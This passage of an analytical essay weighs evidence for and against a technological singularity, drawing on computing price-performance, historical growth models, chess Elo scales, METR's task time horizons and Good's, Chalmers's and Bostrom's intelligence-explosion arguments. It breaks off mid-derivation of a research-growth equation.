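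The claim that the growth rate is rising has held up less well. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. On Kurzweil's curve, it would have doubled in about a year at the start of that period and faster by the end. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the flagship card released in January 2025, offered less than a tenth more computing per inflation-adjusted dollar at list price than its predecessor, while his curve implies nearly six times as much. One product is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the 2022 study.

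Computing has kept growing exponentially, but the acceleration Kurzweil saw in the twentieth century did not continue into the twenty-first. The recent doubling time of two and a half years lies between his figures for 1910 to 1950 (three years) and 1950 to 1966 (two years). Using fewer bits per number has made up part of the difference, but this source of growth is nearly used up because numbers that already take only four bits can't shrink much further.

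### Milestones

Kurzweil's case for acceleration also draws on the history of life and technology, in which he finds major events coming ever closer together. By his account, the first tools took tens of thousands of years to develop, a major change took a century or two by the year 1000, and now it takes a few years. *The Singularity Is Near* plots such events, from the early universe to the internet, by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. Fifteen lists by different compilers show much the same pattern, so Kurzweil concludes that it does not come from any one person's choice of events.

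Modis, who collected those lists, disagrees. He considers two of his fourteen not independent, because one reached him without dates, which he supplied, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Another source was a class assignment that a biology professor posted online. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", came with dates for the whole span from the big bang onwards. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average that Modis calculated from thirteen of the others.

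Even fifteen independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks one milestone from 10 million years ago, one from a million, one from 100,000, and so on. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, and the chart shows a straight line. Anyone who names about as many events from the last thousand years as from the nine thousand before them will produce this pattern, whatever actually happened. Someone who compiled a list the same way in 1900 would have found the acceleration culminating around that year.

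The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar list, running from the origin of life to the information revolution. Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of history, analysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018). He found that the number of milestones per year closely follows the formula C/(T − t), where t is the year and C is about 2. The singular date T is 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's. The formula resembles von Foerster's equation, with milestones in place of people, and gives nearly the same date. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* takes the accuracy of von Foerster's equation as a sign that social evolution obeys simple "macrolaws".

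Taken literally, the version with 2029 implies about one milestone a year by now, each comparable to farming or printing, and infinitely many by the singular date. Korotayev instead reads the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of development begins to slow, as population growth already has. This is reasonable, because the formula must fail, but it is his interpretation, since C/(T − t) doesn't describe a slowdown. The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both compilers worked within a few years of each other and drew on the same general picture of history, so a shared bias towards recent events would also give them similar dates.

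Modis expects the milestones to follow a logistic curve and the slowdown to begin well before 2045. His logistic fit put the midpoint of the curve at about the present and the next milestone in 2033, 38 years after 1995. His other estimate, which uses Kurzweil's supposed knee, put the next milestone in 2008 and the fourth in 2020, by which time they would be arriving every six months. Modis says the two estimates agree well, considering how crude the methods are, but the second has four milestones by 2020 and the first has none before 2033. Nobody can say which did better, because there is no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone. Modis admits that the logistic curve fits only slightly better than the exponential, with too much uncertainty to take either fit seriously.

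Where logistic forecasts can be checked, their ceilings have tended to be too low. In 2005, Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but as the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*, it has reached about 92 per cent in the United States. He also expected world population to stop growing at 9 billion, but the United Nations projects that it will pass that number in 2037. In 2006, he predicted that the number of transistors per processor would grow by less than a factor of 32. Intel's largest chip that year had about 1.7 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, 47 times as many, though it is a different kind of chip. Modis is surely right that growth levels off at some point, but an S-curve that fits the early data well is a poor guide to when that will happen.

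### Economic output

Economic output is a broader measure of technology than computer speed, and its long historical record does show acceleration. In the Princeton CITP post, the computer scientist Ed Felten claims that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population, for example, once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, then at 0.1 and then at 1 per cent. Christiano agrees with Felten about the period since 1950, when world output has grown roughly exponentially, and he doesn't think that growth rates can rise forever. He sees the open question as whether there is room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year, which most people would count as a singularity. Christiano is right about the historical record,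 and Felten's generalisation holds only for the past few generations.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because population rose until incomes returned to subsistence. Population should therefore grow at a rate proportional to its size, which is close to von Foerster's equation. Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

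He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between the last two. If more people means more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. Around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's technology was simpler than Australia's, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. A comparison of five regions that differ in much besides size can't prove the theory, but it doesn't depend on guesses about the world's population a million years ago.

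In Kremer's model, people who become rich enough have fewer children, which weakens the feedback from wealth to population. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), which credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Christiano, concludes that the feedback behind hyperbolic growth broke around 1960, because more wealth no longer led to more people and the number of inventors stopped growing at its old, rising rate.

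In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, also an economist, modeled two million years of estimated world output as a series of exponentials instead of one accelerating curve. His fitted doubling times are about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Each mode grew over a hundred times as fast as the one before. After another transition of the same kind, the economy would double every week or two.

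On Hanson's reading, growth within each mode is steady, and all the acceleration comes from rare jumps between modes. There have been two such jumps, and the growth within a mode does not predict them. His model therefore contains discontinuities, unlike Kurzweil's, but no literal singularity. Hanson says that the record "weakly" suggests a new mode within the next century. The evidence is weak because two transitions are a very small sample. His doubling time of 6.3 years also comes from fitting the model, not from observation. It implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached.

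David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to modeling growth as a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The earlier hyperbolic models were deterministic, so a plague or a depression counted only as an error around a fixed path. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process, so their effects accumulate and the model gives a range of possible futures. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output becomes infinite in nearly all the simulated futures, and the median year for this is 2047.

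Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something, such as natural resources, and not as a forecast. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and could collapse as well as explode. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than his model predicts. The model starts from the level of output in 2019 and has growth return to its ancient pattern of acceleration immediately, which helps explain why the median date is so close.

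We cannot choose firmly between Hanson's steps and Roodman's curve from the available data. Estimates of premodern output mostly combine rough guesses about population with an assumption that people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that the early figures are too unreliable to show smooth acceleration, and that a few separate jumps, above all the industrial revolution, explain the record at least as well. If so, there may be no general law of acceleration to extrapolate, and the next jump would need its own cause.

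In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that such a jump is already under way. He considers an economy in which computing keeps getting cheaper very quickly while most other things do not. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If it replaces them easily, people spend a growing share of their money on it, and growth in the whole economy speeds up towards the pace of the computing sector. If it does not, computing's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, and slower sectors such as housing hold growth back.

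On the demand side, Nordhaus checked whether spending had shifted towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, and on the whole it had not. On the supply side, an approaching singularity should make productivity growth accelerate and raise the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and capital's share was rising so slowly that it would take about a century to reach the level that corresponds to a singularity in his model. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests address the argument's central question, whether cheap computing is speeding up growth in the rest of the economy, and in his data it had hardly done so. The data end before the recent surge of spending on AI, so the tests would be worth repeating.

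### Did the grandmother see more change?

Output figures may also miss how technology changes people's lives. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, born in 1956, compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her lifetime. He has seen the information age, the contraceptive pill and people walking on the moon, "with little to come of it". He concludes that progress has been slower in his lifetime, and that the famous chart showing productivity rising sharply from around 1750 reflects the spread of capitalism more than the advance of technology.

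One reader who commented on the article had set out to confirm Nordmann's impression, but ended up listing well over fifty changes since about 1957, from medical scanners and pacemakers to container shipping and the web. He suspected that people forget improvements once they are used to them. Another reader noticed that the article's illustrated timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and asked what measure could justify the sizes. The same question applies to Kurzweil's milestones. Nordmann's and Kurzweil's arguments both depend on which inventions they count, and their choices favor opposite conclusions.

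Nordmann's figure for child mortality is less open to this objection, but child mortality can't fall below zero. A fall from 20 deaths per hundred children to 4 saves 16 lives, and no later technology can save more than the remaining 4. Declines in child mortality therefore have to slow, even if medicine improves faster than ever. The figure does show that a technology's effect on human life can level off while the technology keeps improving, which is a problem for any argument that infers a transformed society from faster computers.

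Nordmann also ridicules a forecast about brain implants. The implants let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extrapolated that the connection would be as fast as speech by 2020. He objected that sending each bit took intense concentration, and that going further would require a much better understanding of the brain. The forecast missed its date, but it was much closer than his ridicule suggested. In 2023, two American research groups reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation.

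### Data and philosophies of history

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like these depend less on data than on beliefs about how history works. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with sceptics, and identify three questions that each side must answer without proof. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether anyone could recognise it. The second is how long a period of history to base predictions on. The third is whether innovation will outpace its bottlenecks, keep up with them, or fall behind. A transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three, and one who calls the transformation inevitable needs to be certain of them. Fisher and Severini think this takes something closer to faith in technology than to science.

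Fisher and Severini's main example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. The two share much of their data, and Kurzweil says they differ only over how soon the S-curves will level off. Fisher and Severini criticise both. A logistic curve suits something with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet, but Modis fits one to the whole of history and so assumes the ceiling that the fit was supposed to reveal. Kurzweil likewise has to assume that a new paradigm will always arrive in time.

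They understate what the data can settle, though. Von Foerster's equation gave a figure for every year and was wrong. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was a few years early, and the acceleration he expected in computing per dollar has not appeared. These are empirical results that don't depend on anyone's philosophy of history.

Fisher and Severini's point applies most strongly to the choice of period. Growth in world output has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years but not at all over the past sixty. Further measurement of the past will not show which period is the better guide to the next few decades, because that depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. If Kremer is right, the cause was a feedback loop in which better technology led to a larger population, which then produced better technology. The loop broke when birth rates fell, so anyone forecasting that the old acceleration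 will resume has to identify something that could replace the lost population growth.

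## Whether growth in computing is growth in intelligence

Machines are usually proposed as the new source of ideas. If computers could have ideas, building more of them would increase the supply, as having more children once did, and computing power is still growing exponentially. But this assumes that growth in computing is also growth in intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems, with or without consciousness. A chip that performs twice as many calculations per second is by definition twice as fast, but it may not make the machine twice as intelligent, and it isn't obvious what "twice as intelligent" would mean.

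Felten doubts that growth in computing power brings nearly as much growth in other things. In his second post on the singularity for Princeton CITP, he estimates that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. People want computing for what it can do, such as finding new drugs, and he thinks each further doubling brings sharply diminishing returns. He suspects the same is true of machine intelligence, based on evidence from chess.

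### Thirty years of computer chess

Chess federations rank players by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64 per cent of the points from their games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. From the 1980s to 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in an almost straight line, by about 50 points a year, even though the hardware improved exponentially and so, according to Felten, did the algorithms.

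In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) describe a mechanism that helps explain this. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies. If each player has ten options at every turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means a million. Each extra turn multiplies the work by ten, so when a computer's speed grows exponentially, the number of turns it can look ahead grows only linearly.

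Felten then supposes that designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Intelligence would then improve at a rate proportional to log I. Over time t, it would grow roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, though he admits that nobody can know for sure. If he is right, the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow would not happen.

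### Sublinear growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this pattern as a general objection, alongside the objections that research becomes harder and meets bottlenecks. He argues that intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, so doubling computing power less than doubles intelligence. He writes that exponential growth in computing has produced linear growth at best on almost any measure of performance.

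His main evidence is the study of five fields by Thompson and colleagues. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The same increase made three-day weather forecasts a third of a degree more accurate and improved protein-folding predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. At the oil company BP, it raised the success rate of drilling by 43 percentage points, although the rate also fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the field.

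The agreement among the five fields is less striking than it looks, because three of the measures could not have grown exponentially for long. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so BP could have made at most two gains of 43 points. The protein score also has a maximum of 100, and forecast error can't fall below zero. Elo ratings have no built-in limit, so chess and Go are the stronger cases.

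The contributions of hardware and software are also hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but algorithms improved over the same decades and may explain part of that 88 per cent. They cite a study that found a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later by searching 200 million positions a second.

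Thorstad's other argument uses transistor counts instead of performance data. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He asks anyone who accepts the figure to explain what kind of intelligence has grown that much, and why more of it would give a machine extraordinary powers.

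This is a fair challenge to anyone who equates computing with intelligence. But the same history amounts to 25 doublings, and someone could just as well propose that machine intelligence has risen by 25 equal steps. The transistor counts fit both descriptions equally well.

### Linear on which scale?

Elo ratings are logarithmic. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the odds in the stronger player's favour are

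10^(D/400) to 1

where the odds compare the points that each player can expect to score. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore doubles its odds against any fixed opponent about every 2.4 years. The table follows such a program from the year in which it is level with that opponent.

| Years | Rating gained | Odds against the opponent | Share of points won |
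|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

For the same games, the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points follows a logistic curve towards 100 per cent.

Thompson and colleagues' result also depends on the scale. Ten times the computing power brings a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds by four, so the odds are proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6. That relationship is still sublinear, as Thorstad says, but on this scale exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in performance. Measuring skill by the square of the odds would give an exponent of 1.2, which is superlinear.

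Felten anticipates this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He defines an alternative rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating the Elo rating. ExpElo makes identical predictions and has grown exponentially. He still considers Elo the natural measure of chess skill, because officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for organising tournaments, but they don't show that moving up one class represents the same increase in intelligence everywhere on the scale.

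One of Felten's readers, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate proves nothing. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Error rates raise the same problem, because an improvement from 2 per cent errors to 1 per cent can be counted as a gain of one percentage point in accuracy, a halving of errors, or a doubling of the number of images handled between mistakes. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten calls the numerical measurement of intelligence "fraught with complexity".

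If a number ranks machines correctly, so does any increasing function of that number. In Felten's model of slow self-improvement, intelligence I grows at the rate log I. If someone reports progress as J = e^I instead, J grows at the rate J log log J, which is faster than exponential, even though the machines go through the same stages on the same dates. Calling the growth of intelligence linear or exponential therefore requires justifying a scale on which equal steps, or equal ratios, mean the same thing throughout.

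Some facts don't depend on the scale used to measure skill. Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in a match in 1997, and chess skill has a ceiling because no program can improve on perfect play. Felten thought that programs were close to that ceiling. Drawing on research by Ken Regan, he put the rating of perfect play at about 3600. The best programs were at 3400 to 3500 when he wrote, so he expected their ratings to flatten within a few years. By July 2021, according to Thompson and colleagues, Stockfish 13 had reached 3547. But the ceiling is a limit of the game, and a more intelligent machine could still improve at harder tasks.

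The problem of scales weakens the case for a singularity more than the case against it. Defenders of the argument from acceleration infer a singularity from the shape of a curve, so they need a scale on which intelligence accelerates and on which the gains bring the powers they predict. A sceptic only has to point out that they haven't supplied one. But the sceptic can't use linear Elo ratings as evidence that progress is slow. In 1967, the chess program MacHack finished its first tournament with one draw and four losses, and after thirty years of roughly linear progress a machine could beat the world champion.

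### Hours of human work

Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to propose a measure on which machine performance has grown exponentially and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. Less than a year later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is measured in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

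To measure it, METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170, which take humans from one second to 16 hours. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, METR estimates the length.

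Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to the time people take to do a task, not the time a model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

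When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the old pace, the one-hour horizon would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

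METR's measure grows exponentially, as Thorstad requested, and its units are easier to justify than Elo's, since two hours of labour are twice as much as one and employers pay for them accordingly. But a two-hour task is not necessarily twice as difficult as a one-hour task, and the same results can also look linear. The range from one second to 16 hours covers about sixteen doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks that a model completes. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then correspond to a linear rise in that share of about 6 points every seven months.

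Taking the hours literally as a measure of intelligence leads to odd results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. The gain of 199 minutes in seven months would then exceed all the field's progress from its beginnings to o3. Measured in doublings, the same gain was 1.4 out of many. Hours are a sensible unit for the amount of labour a model might replace, but they don't show how much more intelligent it has become.

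Time horizons need careful interpretation even as a measure of the labour AI can do. In a January note, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

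### Has growth sped up?

A fall in the doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months raises the annual growth in horizons from about threefold to about tenfold. If doubling times kept shrinking this way, growth would be faster than exponential and might be hyperbolic. This is hard to judge from the estimates METR has published over the past year, because they depend on the period and the tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
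|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, expanded tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Models since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Models since 2024, expanded tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The estimated horizon grew faster after 2023 or 2024 than over the whole period, whichever set of tasks METR used. But expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It also cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The latest doubling time is no shorter than those METR had previously found for models since 2024. These figures fit a single rise in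 the growth rate better than a rate that keeps rising, although the changing tasks prevent a clean comparison. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

Errors in the human times can change the horizons substantially while having little effect on their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because an error that multiplies all the task times by the same factor changes every model's horizon by that factor too. An error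 that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend, which is a real possibility because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its expanded set that take eight hours or more.

Even if the growth rate did rise around 2024, the rise may be a few years of faster growth from a new training method rather than a lasting change in the law of growth. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an acceleration on three measures, but they are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. AI companies have directed much of this training at such tasks. Spending on a new method can grow much faster than total spending while the method takes up a small part of the budget, but that growth has to slow once the method takes up most of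 it.

Cheaper hardware alone cannot explain a trend this fast. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, the performance per dollar of graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles eight times in that period, a gain of about 300-fold. The horizon has therefore grown far more than in proportion to hardware performance per dollar, the opposite of what Thorstad describes. The difference has to come from better methods and from companies spending much more on computing. METR's trend is good evidence that AI models have improved very quickly, but it does not show that intelligence doubles whenever computing power does.

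The horizon could grow faster than exponentially without an explosion of ability. METR mentions a good argument that such growth will come eventually. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and no exponential curve reaches infinity. Like the mean time between failures in Ord's example, the horizon can diverge while the system remains finite. Forecasts that include this effect are very sensitive to how quickly it sets in. In one model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing that assumption alone can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

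### Easy questions and open-ended work

Any single number for intelligence also has to combine abilities that have developed very unevenly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Yet AI models still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 such questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

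The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Some of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. Across all the models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were on questions about images, where more time to reason helped far less than it did on text.

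Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they chose failures that would look absurd, so these figures do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The exam does show that a system can be better than nearly everyone at mathematics and still count mugs less reliably than a child. To place such a system on one scale of intelligence, someone has to decide how much weight to give each ability.

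The exam and the time horizons are compatible because a model can recover from errors in a long task. The exam gives it one turn to answer, with no later steps in which to notice an error. If every error in a long task were fatal, a model that made one in 3 per cent of its steps would get through a hundred steps only about 5 per cent of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

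Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons there grew at the current pace for software, a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of about two years. A widening gap would be a more serious problem for the extrapolation, and the writer Ramez Naam reports one for work inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. A company's own work is a more direct test of practical usefulness than a set of self-contained tasks, though a few months at one company are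 weak evidence of a trend.

METR has found capability harder to measure as models improve. In May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. Having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Companies can also train models on any task that a computer can grade, so models may do better on such tasks than on other work of the same length.

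For its November update, METR therefore added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Results like these are hard to convert into hours, because a computer can't check the answers and experts have to judge each attempt.

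## Whether machines that do research would change the curve

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that its causes will stay much the same. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that one of those causes will change. So far, people have directed the research behind better computers, and their brains have not improved along with the computers. If machines took over the research, each advance would also produce better researchers. Growth could then speed up even if computing had grown exponentially at a steady rate for a century, so steady past growth isn't evidence against the argument. Past acceleration would support it only if machines had caused the acceleration.

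### From Good's machine to Bostrom's crossover

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so if people could design it, it could design something better than itself.

Good's argument establishes one step of improvement, but an explosion takes many, and the gains might shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first. Good's premises therefore don't justify his certainty that an explosion would follow.

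Chalmers's 2010 paper sets the argument out more carefully:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. He makes an exception to all three for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war or a decision not to build them. The second premise depends on how people reach AI. If they can keep improving the method they use, it should eventually produce AI beyond the human level.

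The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations, which takes about six years if a generation lasts a month and 73 years if it lasts a year.

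Chalmers supports the thesis by noting that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, so a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone builds. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. Both replies are good. Chalmers says the thesis "always" holds, and although a few dozen generations would be enough, one example can't support even that.

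Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaces the thesis with an equation:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but the system contributes more as it improves. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work.

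In Bostrom's worked example, the human effort stays constant and the system's effort is proportional to I. Bostrom also assumes that constant effort had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if each new unit gets easier to add, so recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. If I is 1 at the crossover, where the two efforts are equal, the equation becomes

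dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

with k = (ln 2)/18 per month. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18.

The result depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. Everything else in the example stays the same across the table, including the speed of improvement at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | I after 18 months | I after 5 years |
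|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | infinite | past the singularity |
| Stays constant | 3.0 | 19 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Rises in proportion to I² | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In every row, the system does most of its own research from the start. We therefore could not tell whether an explosion would follow just from learning that AI had taken over AI research.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including better hardware, more training data and the chance that only one software insight is missing. Thorstad grants that hardware and data would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough, and he thinks appealing to a software insight merely restates the hope of an explosion. He also disputes the assumption of constant effort, because the chip industry kept Moore's law going by putting far more work into it.

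### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones are caught first, and those left are warier and live deeper. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind each doubling in Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers wouldn't help, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

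The objection is right about the problems, but a self-improving system also gains researchers. Ord shows how to weigh one effect against the other, using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of people is fixed, any β above zero rules out even exponential growth.

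Suppose instead that AI does the research and A is its computational efficiency. A fixed stock of computers, C, then supplies labour L = CA, because a program that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

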